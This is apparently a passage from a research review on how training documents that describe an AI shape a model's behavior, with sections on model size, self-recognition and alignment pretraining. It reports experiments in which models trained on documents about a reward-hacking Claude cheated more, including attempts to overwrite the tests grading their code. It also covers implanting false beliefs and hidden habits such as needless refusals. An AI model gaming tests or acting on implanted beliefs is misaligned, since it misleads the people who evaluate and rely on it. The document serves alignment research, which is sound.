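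Even the smallest models eventually described the chatbots' tasks as well as the largest did, although they needed more training data. More data helped them much less with acting on those descriptions. A small model that fails to act on a description may therefore have learned it well, and generating more documents about it may not help.

### How much of the gain is skill at the tasks?

A larger model also knows more calling codes and more antonyms. It would do better as Aardvark or Raccoon even if it were no better at using what it had learned from descriptions. Its accuracy can be split into two parts:

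accuracy from the description = accuracy with an instruction in the prompt × r,

where r is the share of that accuracy that remains when the model has only seen the description in training. Suppose that a small model gives half of the calling codes correctly when told to, and that r is 0.6. It scores 30% as Aardvark. A larger model that knows 80% of the codes scores 48% with the same r, so its score rises by 18 points without any improvement in how it uses descriptions.

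Berglund and colleagues estimated the first part by putting the task description in the prompt, after some examples of following instructions for other tasks. Accuracy again rose with model size and was always higher than when the description appeared only in training. The gap was wider at 175 billion parameters than at 6.7 billion, so much of GPT-3's improvement over that range could have come from greater skill at the tasks. The ratio r did not change consistently with size, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with less noise and on much larger models.

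A newer experiment separates the two parts more clearly. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items and wrote five multiple-choice questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and one question is about the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. The researchers tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

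The two smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt. Models with 3 billion parameters or more answered well with the news in the prompt, but poorly after finetuning on it in a few fixed sentence patterns. The models became able to reason about the news between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but a further tenfold increase in size did not let them learn it properly from such limited text.

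Better data closed much of this gap. Each model wrote questions about the news, answered them with the news in its prompt, and then trained on the answers without the news. The larger models then did almost as well on mathematics and programming as they had with the news in their prompts. Some of these questions and answers show how to apply the news, which goes beyond rewording it. Paraphrases alone were ineffective in one comparison with the 14-billion-parameter model.

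### Descriptions against contrary demonstrations

In the chatbot study, nothing in the training data contradicted the descriptions of the seven chatbots. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested descriptions that conflicted with the pattern in the demonstrations. Meinke and Evans were concerned about a model that behaves well in every example up to its release but was also trained on predictions that AIs will turn on people in some later year. If larger models relied more on such statements and less on examples, good behavior in tests would be weaker evidence of good behavior later.

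Their first experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat. In the demonstrations, an assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair, but refused to give any about parts of the body, such as an infected ear. Its refusals began with "Sorry" and its advice with "Sure". The researchers left four body parts and four objects out of the demonstrations and instead described how chatbots should respond to questions about them, using 200 phrasings for each instruction. The descriptions said that chatbots should answer questions about two of the body parts and two of the objects, and refuse questions about the rest. In the prompts for writing these descriptions, the researchers also asked for the topic to come early, as in "When questioned about [TOPIC], chat bots should always refuse to answer", so the situation generally came before the response.

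Meinke and Evans measured how far the descriptions moved the model in the direction they called for. They compared a model D, trained only on the demonstrations, with a model M that had also trained on the descriptions. For a question about a given body part or object, the direction-adjusted effect is

DAE = s × [ log( p_M(Sure) / p_M(Sorry) ) − log( p_D(Sure) / p_D(Sorry) ) ].

The factor s is +1 if the descriptions call for advice and −1 if they call for refusal, so a positive result always means that the model moved in the direction the descriptions call for. Each logarithm is the log odds that the reply begins with "Sure" rather than "Sorry". The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

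Over 20 training runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. To see what this means for behavior, suppose that the model trained on demonstrations gives advice about knees 1% of the time:

odds before = 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 0.0101

odds after = 0.0101 × e^0.58 ≈ 0.0101 × 1.79 ≈ 0.018

probability after = 0.018 / 1.018 ≈ 1.8%.

The paper gives 3% for this example, which seems to be an error. A rise from 1% to 3% would take about 1.12 nats, and even the top of the confidence interval gives only 2.5%. Meinke and Evans already call the effect very weak, and the correction makes it weaker. However, the same 0.58 nats would raise a probability of 50% to 64%. So a description can matter more when the demonstrations leave the choice open, which fits what Baines and colleagues later found with their shipping clerk.

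### Little growth over a range of 500 times

The second experiment by Meinke and Evans tested the effect of model size. The models learned to write short profiles of teachers from different countries. In the demonstrations, about 80% of teachers from European countries were men and about 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Descriptions stated the opposite pattern for a country without demonstrations, for example that nearly all teachers in Italy are women.

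All the models picked up the pattern in the demonstrations and extended it to new countries on the same continent. The descriptions moved them away from it, but not far. The researchers also ran three harder versions, to check that the models were not just matching words such as "Italy" and "female". The table gives the effect in nats for GPT-3, whose smallest version they put at 330 million parameters:

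| Version of the test | 330 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country in descriptions and prompt | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Prompt names the capital instead | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

In the first row, a model with over 500 times as many parameters shows less than twice the effect. If a model would otherwise make 20% of Italian teachers women, an effect of 0.31 nats raises this to about 25%, and 0.52 nats raises it to about 30%. The descriptions imply a figure of roughly 90%, which would take about 3.6 nats. Adding descriptions that matched the demonstrations made the effect vary even less with model size, from 0.61 nats for the smallest model to 0.64 for the largest.

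The pattern looks different in the last row, where the descriptions said "women" and the profile had to say "Female". The smallest model showed almost no effect, while the largest showed 0.35 nats. This suggests that size helps more when the model has to connect different words with the same meaning. But the growth with size mostly disappeared when the training data also included descriptions that matched the demonstrations, since even the smallest model then reached 0.31 nats.

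Model family mattered more than size. Llama-2 moved by 1.46 nats with 7 billion parameters and by 0.99 with 13 billion. The smaller Llama responded nearly three times as strongly as the largest GPT-3. The researchers trained the Llama models with their own settings and GPT-3 through OpenAI's service, so the difference between the families may come from the training rather than the models.

These results don't contradict the steeper curve from the chatbots. The chatbot study counted correct replies, and a small change in a model's probabilities can change its reply. For a model that always writes its most probable reply, a shift of 0.4 nats could take the described reply from 45% to 55% and turn a failure into a success. The same shift from 5% would reach only 7% and leave the score at zero. The teacher experiment also had demonstrations that opposed the descriptions, and its task was within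 a small model's abilities, since writing "Female" takes no special skill, while replying as Aardvark requires knowledge of calling codes. If much of the chatbots' improvement came from skill at the tasks, the teacher experiment should therefore show a flatter curve, as it does.

A third task, on weather reports, used only the largest GPT-3. Descriptions of a month as sunny or rainy shifted the model's predictions by 0.34 nats, enough to raise a 20% chance of rain to 26%. When the weather alternated between even and odd years, the descriptions had no measurable effect.

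### Documents about Claude and reward hacking

Hu and colleagues used large sets of documents about Claude instead of single sentences about invented chatbots. One set, of 149.9 million tokens, portrayed a Claude that often reward hacks, and the other, of 92.3 million tokens, portrayed a Claude that never does. They trained base models on one set or the other for three passes. The difference in length probably mattered little, because most of the change in behavior came within about the first 59 million tokens.

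The researchers tested a series of internal models labeled by size, from S to XL, and a Claude Haiku base model from outside the series. They did not give parameter counts for the series. The models were tested on machine-written tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat slightly. One task was to write a persuasive review of a phone, and exaggerating its features or playing down reported problems counted as reward hacking. The prompt included example conversations, all honest.

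| Model | Before the documents | Claude reward hacks | Claude never reward hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

In the units Meinke and Evans used, the XL model's rise from 4.7% to 9.1% is about 0.7 nats. This is similar to the effect they found, but it took far more text.

Two models in the series broke the pattern. The documents about a reward-hacking Claude did not increase reward hacking in L, and Hu and colleagues do not know why. The documents about an honest Claude did not reduce it in S, possibly because that model had trouble with the test itself. Between 10% and 15% of its replies were off topic or failed to stay on task.

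The trend with size was clearer in the models' written reasoning. Before training on the documents, fewer than 1% of replies involved reasoning about how to maximize reward. The documents about a reward-hacking Claude raised this share in every model, and by more in the larger ones. In XL it rose from 0.5% to 7.3%. The trend may be clearer because reasoning about reward is easier to recognize than reward hacking, which often had no clear boundary in these tasks. For example, a classifier had to decide whether a description of a painting was too pretentious. Larger models may also have taken up the idea of seeking reward more readily than they changed their behavior.

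Even the documents about an honest Claude raised reward-seeking reasoning in XL, to 2.2%. Some of them argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward, and the model apparently learned to think about reward as well as intent. A larger model may pick up more of what a document implies, including things its writer did not mean to teach.

Most of these effects weakened after further training. Hu and colleagues first gave Haiku minimal reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. The version trained on documents about reward hacking then tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary version. More realistic post-training reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero and removed almost all of the increase in deceptive behavior. Small differences in reward hacking remained, and reinforcement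 learning generally preserved more of the effect than supervised training did. The researchers used only one of the two at a time, and expect a normal sequence of both would remove more.

Documents may still affect how a model learns later, even after their effect on its behavior has faded. In another experiment, supervised training first left the models with very little reward-seeking behavior. The researchers then rewarded them for hacking, and the models that had been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude became substantially more reward-seeking than the others. Hu and colleagues did not repeat the post-training experiments across their size series, so their results don't show whether the documents' effects survive post-training better in larger models.

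### Belief in models up to 72 billion parameters

In the broadest recent comparison of model sizes, Slocum and colleagues taught six false facts about the world, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, to Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The training instilled the facts at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones. Size made little difference to answers to open questions because most models gave the false answer nearly every time. The increase with size appeared in harder tests, such as choosing between detailed accounts of the true and false versions.

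Larger models have learned more that contradicts a false claim, but Slocum and colleagues suggest that they come to believe it more strongly because they generalize better from a limited amount of finetuning text. The trend also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on conversations instead of documents, and the largest model believed the facts most strongly. But they developed their method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which also gave the best results of the open models, so part of the trend in the Llama 3 family may come from this choice.

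There is less evidence on whether current models act on descriptions than on whether they believe them. Baines and colleagues found that their midtraining documents had no effect on Gemma 3 4B at any dose they tried but a strong effect on the 12-billion-parameter version. This is consistent with a minimum size for acting on descriptions, but it compares only two models on one task. No one appears to have repeated the original chatbot experiment across the sizes of a recent model family.

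### Does a larger model need fewer rewordings?

Needing fewer documents is different from acting more reliably once there are enough. Berglund and colleagues found that larger models needed less data both to recall descriptions and to act on them. Park and colleagues found a similar result when they finetuned models on self-written questions. On the mathematics news, models with 3 billion parameters or more reached about the same accuracy when they had used the same amount of computation.

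A common estimate of the computation C needed to train a model with N parameters on D tokens is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

With training compute (C) fixed, a 32-billion-parameter model can process only about a tenth as much text as a 3-billion-parameter one. Equal accuracy therefore means the larger model learned about as much from a tenth of the text. Park and colleagues call this preliminary. Each model also trained on questions it had written itself, so the larger model may have had better text.

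To separate these two explanations, they trained each of the six models on the questions written by each of the others. Good results required both the model being trained and the model writing the questions to be large enough. A strong model could do better than the weak model that had written its training data, but making one of the two larger did not smoothly make up for the other being too small.

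Lee and colleagues found, by contrast, that it hardly mattered which model rewrote their documents in other genres. But explaining a text that is in the prompt, as their models did, is easier than working out the consequences of a new mathematical operation, which a model with half a billion parameters often gets wrong. For documents about an AI's conduct, a weaker model may be good enough to restate a rule in a new genre, but a stronger one should write the cases in which the rule has unexpected consequences.

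When Park and colleagues placed the news itself in the conversation before each question and answer, training on the answers taught models of every size they tested almost nothing. If the definition of addiplication appears a few lines above, for example, the model can already predict the answer 28, so training hardly changes its parameters. A document that states a rule and then applies it may have the same weakness, and using a larger model would not fix this, because larger models are better at using earlier text to predict what follows.

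Repetition was also an inadequate substitute for variety at both model sizes tested in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), which compares Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Some models were trained on one sentence in two formats, and others on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. After training on the repeated sentence, both sizes often gave answers that were only roughly right, and their accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. Varied training gave better strict accuracy on questions that required the model to apply the fact. The larger model is only twice the size of the smaller one, so a much larger model might still suffer less from repetition.

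Variety can be more useful to a large model than to a small one. Lee and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. With small batches, paraphrases helped the three larger models but slightly harmed the smallest. Adding the same material in other genres helped the smallest model little, while among the larger three the benefit grew with size. A preliminary test on two documents, using human-written explanations, showed the same trend.

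So a large model may need fewer documents to reach a given standard and still lose more than a small one if those documents are all alike. Lee and colleagues used one learning rate for all sizes. It was lower than the rates used to pretrain their two largest models, and they think this may have hidden part of the benefit of size.

Size also seems to matter for facts that the training text rarely mentions. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) compared models of various sizes and designs trained on the same text. Most did about equally well on common facts, but they differed notably on rare ones. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes work by researchers at Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere in which small models sometimes failed to learn rare tasks reliably even after extremely long training. The article suggests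 making such tasks more frequent in the training data as an alternative to using a larger model. A developer with a small model might do the same for a rule that appears in only a few documents, such as where to send refund requests above $340, although neither source tested descriptions of an AI.

### Size and reversal

Reversal is the only condition where size made no visible difference. Every GPT-3 and Llama-1 model that Berglund and colleagues tested scored near zero when the order was reversed. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model needs practice in producing the missing half, which gives a reason to expect this result, since adding parameters does not add such practice to the training text.

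GPT-5's smaller gap on facts from Wikipedia does not settle whether size eventually helps, and no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared model sizes on reversal with invented facts. A simple experiment would be to finetune every size of one recent model family on facts about invented people, always with the name first, and then ask for the names.

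## Does it matter whether the model recognizes itself in the description?

A large model can learn a varied, well-ordered set of documents about an AI and still treat them as facts about another system. In most of the chatbot tests, the prompt included a name, such as Pangolin, that identified whose reply the model should write. A deployed assistant often gets a request with no name in it. To act on a description then, the model has to connect the AI described with the one whose replies it is writing. Including the right name in the prompt helps, but no experiment seems to have measured how much this connection matters when the name is absent.

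### What Brad Pitt doesn't know

Berglund and colleagues explain the problem with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt loses his memory and, not knowing his own name, reads a newspaper article about a film star called Brad Pitt. He learns facts about the star but lacks the self-locating knowledge that they are true of himself. If the article mentions that Pitt needs medication every day, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be the man described.

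A model's self-locating knowledge is its knowledge that a description is about itself. A model might learn from research papers how models of its kind could get a high score on a safety test, but without self-locating knowledge it would not use this information when it takes the test. The important question is whether a description changes the replies the model gives in its own role. The term "self-locating knowledge" does not imply that the model has any inner experience.

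Pretraining gives a model little reason to connect descriptions of AI to itself, because it rewards predicting human writing, not making accurate statements about the model. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) analyzes 42,500 continuations sampled from Pythia-410M, a small base model, using questions such as "Are you conscious?" Only 62 (0.15%) contained a first-person statement by an AI. Third-person references to an AI, such as "the chatbot replied", appeared in 29% of base-model continuations. After post-training, the model mostly writes as the AI instead of about it.

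This matters for midtraining, which teaches a model about an assistant before it has learned to speak as one. Post-training then has to connect the model to the assistant described. Newer base models may start with more of that connection, because the web now contains many conversations with chatbots. In a 2026 experiment, the base model OLMo-3-32B wrongly identified itself as GPT in about 26% of its answers to questions about its identity, and as Claude in 4%.

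### When the prompt names only the maker

In Experiment 1c, the two-hop chatbot test, Berglund and colleagues gave each chatbot two aliases, such as "Latent's AI assistant" for Pangolin. The training set contained the same reworded descriptions and auxiliary demonstrations as before, plus reworded sentences linking the names to the aliases, such as "Latent released Pangolin". No training document mentioned both an alias and a task, and the test prompt used only the alias, so it shared no keywords with the sentence about German.

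The best model, LLaMA-1 with 13 billion parameters, averaged 9% across the seven chatbots. It had scored 23% when the prompt contained the chatbot's name. If the model acts on a description equally well once it has found the right chatbot, the share of cases c in which it finds the chatbot is roughly

c = two-hop accuracy / one-hop accuracy = 0.09 / 0.23 ≈ 0.39.

This estimate is rough because a few correct replies could be luck and the wording of the prompt had a large effect. With one wording, GPT-3 mostly replied in German. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, since nothing in the prompt pointed to German. The low average therefore includes at least one clear success.

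Word order probably matters for this extra step too. "Latent released Pangolin" trains the model to go from the maker to the chatbot, as the prompt requires. "Pangolin is a product of Latent" trains it in the other direction, which the reversal curse suggests would not help.

Developers face a similar problem when their customers rename an assistant. For example, Anthropic's constitution allows a business to present Claude as "Aria from TechCorp". If the prompt mentions only Aria, documents about Claude's conduct can affect the replies only if something also links Aria to Claude.

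However, Experiment 1c only partly resembles Brad Pitt's situation. The prompt still identified a particular AI and asked how it would respond. The model had to connect two ways of referring to a chatbot, but it didn't have to recognize that either one referred to itself.

### Telling Qwen that it is Qwen

Another experiment from 2026 comes closer, because its documents were about the model being tested. For each test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 documents, averaging 1,000 tokens each, in which Qwen holds a false belief. In one set, Qwen wrongly thinks the enzyme pyruvate dehydrogenase can work without lipoic acid. The documents also gave the correct answer. The researchers mixed in two ordinary web pages for every document and included no demonstrations of Qwen making the mistake.

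They then asked 16 questions. Eight were about Qwen's supposed mistake, which tested recall. The other eight were about the subject itself, to see whether the model would make the mistake. They repeated the questions under five conditions, which differed in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins:

- a short prompt telling the model that it is Qwen3
- a long prompt about Qwen, similar to those of commercial assistants
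- a short prompt telling the model that it is Claude
- an instruction to role-play Qwen3 as accurately as possible
- no system prompt

Under all five conditions, the model recalled that Qwen makes the mistake. But it made the mistake more often with the three prompts that mentioned Qwen, and most often when instructed to role-play. In an example that the researchers picked for its contrast, the model answered correctly when told it was Claude. When told it was Qwen, it said the enzyme does not need lipoic acid and invented a chemical mechanism to explain why.

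Some habits followed the same pattern. After training on documents in which Qwen refuses harmless questions about China, such as what gifts to bring to a funeral in Beijing, the model refused more of these questions when told it was Qwen. After training on documents in which Qwen often uses the name "Thorne", it also used that name more when told it was Qwen.

The model was less likely to adopt a false belief that could harm the user. Nickel carbonyl is highly toxic and can form at room temperature, but one set of documents described Qwen as believing that it forms only under industrial conditions. The model adopted this belief less than the one about lipoic acid. It hardly adopted the false beliefs about the dangers of ether and hydrofluoric acid. Only the role-play instruction had much effect on whether it called eating laundry detergent pods safe.

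One possible reason is that post-training had taught the model to avoid harm. Another is that the harmful claims were less plausible. The researchers doubt the second explanation, but Slocum and colleagues found that plausibility accounted for much of the difference in how well models learned false facts.

There were other exceptions. A harmless false belief about hemoglobin had little effect even with the Qwen prompts. The belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from space appeared just as often when the model was told it was Claude, perhaps because the model already knew this common misconception. The researchers also trained the model on documents about Qwen's reward hacking and measured how readily it agreed with users' political views. The short Qwen prompt produced the expected changes, but results with the long Qwen prompt were similar to those with no prompt.

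### Why a model might correct its own mistake

The researchers also tried putting the documents in the prompt instead of training on them. The model still reported that Qwen makes the mistake, but it did not make the mistake itself under any of the system prompts. This is unusual, since models generally use information better when it is in the prompt. But the comparison was uneven, because the prompt included at most 30,000 tokens of documents, or about 30 documents instead of 20,000, and presented them as a strange first message from a user. Documents about habits could change the model's behavior when placed in the prompt, but on the questions about China, the Claude prompt produced a higher score than the Qwen prompt.

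If a model knows that it is Qwen and that Qwen is wrong about lipoic acid, it also has a good reason to give the correct answer. Similarly, a person who reads that he always forgets his keys might check his pockets because he recognizes himself in the description. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model did not recognize itself.

The researchers chose false beliefs because of this conflict. They wanted to know whether the model predicts what Qwen would say, including Qwen's errors, or uses everything it knows to do what Qwen is meant to do. They had thought the model might adopt the false beliefs much more strongly than it did, and they regard the result as negative overall. They think the second description mostly fits Qwen3-32B better.

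### A name or an instruction?

The system prompt might also work as an instruction. "You are Qwen3" may lead the model to play Qwen, just as "You are a pirate" would lead it to play a pirate. The researchers consider this very plausible.

Another of their tests supports this. They trained the model on events from 2025 and on documents saying that Qwen's knowledge ends in October 2024. A model acting as the Qwen in these documents should refuse to answer questions about the 2025 events, even though it has learned the answers.

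| System prompt | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Role-play Qwen3 | 17% |
| Long Qwen prompt | 6% |
| Short Qwen prompt | 5% |
| Short Claude prompt | 2% |
| None | 0% |

The explicit instruction to play Qwen had by far the largest effect. The model is Qwen whether or not a prompt mentions it, so if training had firmly connected the documents with the model itself, the model should have refused some questions in the last row, where it wasn't told its name. In the tests of false beliefs, too, the results without a system prompt were closer to those with the Claude prompt.

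Some models depend heavily on the prompt for their identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both answered Claude 2.0. When system prompts gave models their true identities, the models associated their own names more with themselves and with positive words. Although this was a test of word associations, it shows that a name in the prompt can do more than help a model look up facts.

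To separate the effects of identity and instruction, the researchers who studied Qwen propose training the model to answer questions about itself the way it does when given the system prompt, then removing the prompt. If the documents still had more effect, a current instruction could not be the reason.

The OLMo-3-32B experiment, which had a different purpose, changed the model's identity without a system prompt. The researchers finetuned models on 1,000 everyday questions with answers written by Claude Sonnet 4, after removing examples that mentioned AI models or their makers. OLMo-3-32B then identified itself as Claude in 53% of its answers, compared with 3% after training on answers written by people. It had probably learned in pretraining to associate Claude's style with Claude's name.

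After the same training, a much larger Qwen model identified itself as Claude 40% of the time, but it did not adopt Claude's other behavior. When asked about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China in all five answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 hedged in all five. The test had only 20 sensitive questions, and the model did not call itself Claude most of the time. Still, the result suggests that a model's answer to "Who are you?" may be a poor measure of whether it will act on descriptions of the AI it names.

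### Documents about AIs in general

A developer could also train on documents about AIs in general, so the model would not have to recognize its own name. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models, including the most advanced ones, mostly describe AI assistants in general when they describe their own behavior. If a model's knowledge of itself is this generic, a generic description might influence it about as much as one that names it. But the paper did not test how models respond to training documents.

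Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive experiment with general documents in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four versions of the training text. One was ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. The other two added synthetic documents in which AIs face high-stakes decisions, choosing the harmful action in one version and the acceptable action in the other. These documents included news articles, research papers and film plots, and made up about 1% of the text.

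The test questions described such a decision and offered two options. For example, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Before post-training, every prompt told the model that it was an AI. Afterwards, the researchers tested it both with and without the sentence "You are an AI assistant." The table gives the share of harmful choices:

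| Training text | Before post-training | After, not told it is an AI | After, told it is an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 35% | 41% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Documents about harmful choices added | 51% | 27% | 27% |
| Documents about acceptable choices added | 9% | 13% | 12% |

Documents about acceptable choices had a large effect, and most of it remained after post-training. They also reduced harmful choices from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which the researchers had generated no documents. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about harmful choices made fewer harmful choices after post-training than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make such behavior easier to correct in later training.

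The last two columns provide some evidence on self-recognition because they show the same models answering the same questions. Telling the model trained on ordinary web text that it was an AI raised its harmful choices by 6 points, and by nearly 10 points on the separate questions. The model trained on little text about AI hardly changed. One would expect this if being told it is an AI connects a model with the text about AIs in its training data, much of which is negative.

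The same sentence had the opposite effect on Llama-2 7B, reducing its harmful choices from 44% to 30%. Its developer's post-training may have taught it that an AI assistant behaves well. The connection was never entirely absent in these tests, since questions about designing a successor model imply that the reader is an AI. The documents also narrate what AIs chose to do, so they are not pure descriptions.

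Tice and colleagues also tried an invented identity. They wrote 28,872 stories about a virtuous character known only as a "special token", added them to midtraining, and then told the model that it was a special token. It made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary web text. However, they had also removed most discussion of AI from its other training text, which by itself reduces harmful choices. The stories worked much less well than the documents about AIs, but the stories and documents also differed in style and subject, so the invented identity may not be the reason.

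### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI used stories about good and bad AIs from the same collection to train a model the size of its o4-mini. One copy got about 340 million tokens of documents about acceptable choices, another got the same amount about harmful choices, and a third got neither. All three then went through the same reinforcement learning, which included no safety training.

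On the two-option questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. They were smaller still on questions with no matching documents. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the copy trained on descriptions of good AIs and the copy trained on descriptions of bad AIs did about equally well. But the first did better on a test of blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy in every conversation test. In the agent tests, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

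One possible explanation is a weak connection between the model and the AIs in the documents. In one document, an AI called Astra monitors code in a data center and must choose between honesty and deception. In one agent test, the model gets a programming task that it can complete only by cheating, and nothing in the task links the model to Astra. The two-option questions, by contrast, put the model in the position of an AI facing the kind of decision the documents describe.

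The results fit two other explanations just as well. The agent tests are also further from the documents in subject and format, and the effect weakened as this distance grew. Later reinforcement learning could have overwhelmed the effect, since scores on nearly all of the conversation tests changed considerably during it. OpenAI's researchers add that 340 million tokens may have been too few. Tice and colleagues got large effects from about 500 million tokens added at the end of pretraining, but in a small model with simpler post-training.

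Neither study isolates the effect of self-recognition. Tice and colleagues varied what the AIs in the documents did, but in their main experiment those AIs were never identified as the model itself. OpenAI did the same with a different model and different later training.

### Changing only the name

Baines and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection directly. They reminded a version of Gemma 3 27B, which had trained on documents about the shipping charter, that it was an AI dispatcher. Neither this reminder nor telling it to follow the Charter by name significantly increased its Charter choices. Only a full description of the rules in the prompt helped. They also added phrases such as "AI dispatch clerk online" to the replies in a smaller model's training examples, but this had no strong effect either.

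This is some evidence that a weak connection was not the main problem in that task. But the documents were about AI dispatchers, and the model was already dispatching ships, so a reminder may have added little. The result is weaker evidence about an assistant that has to recognize itself without such a clue.

A better test would use two sets of documents that are identical except for the name of the AI. Suppose that in one set Qwen sends refund requests above $340 to a particular office, and that in the other Claude does. The researchers would train a copy of Qwen on each set and then give both copies refund requests, with no name in the prompt. If B is the share of requests that a copy handles as described, the effect of the name is

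N = B(documents about Qwen) − B(documents about Claude).

If the first copy follows the rule in 40% of cases and the second in 15%, N is 25 percentage points. The documents differ only in the name, so the name must cause the difference. A third set of documents, about AI assistants in general, would show whether a generic description works as well as a personal one. The experiment would need several arbitrary rules, because a model may assign a higher probability to some habits in Claude than in Qwen.

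Unrelated text would not be enough as the only comparison for testing whether self-recognition matters. *The Quine Test* (2026) put descriptions of models in the prompt, some written by the model being tested and some by other models. Both kinds moved the model's behavior further from normal, on average, than unrelated prose did, and a longer description of itself did not bring a model closer to its usual behavior. Text about an AI can evidently change a model's behavior without making the model more like the AI described.

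Repeating the test with names in the prompt would help show whether the model is role-playing. If a name works only as an instruction, Qwen should follow the Claude documents when told it is Claude about as well as it follows the Qwen documents when told it is Qwen. To separate self-recognition from the other two explanations for OpenAI's results, researchers could test each copy before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks similar to the documents and on tasks unlike them.

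No one appears to have published this experiment. The study of Qwen changed the name in the prompt but not in the documents. Documents about Claude and Gemini have changed those models' behavior, but those studies had no matching set under another name. *AuditBench* (2026) has much of the necessary material. It trained models to have hidden habits, using 40,000 generated documents for each habit, all about a fictional AI called PRISM-4. It also used a language model to score how strongly each habit appeared in conversation. Replacing "PRISM-4" with the tested model's own name in a copy of those documents would provide the missing comparison.
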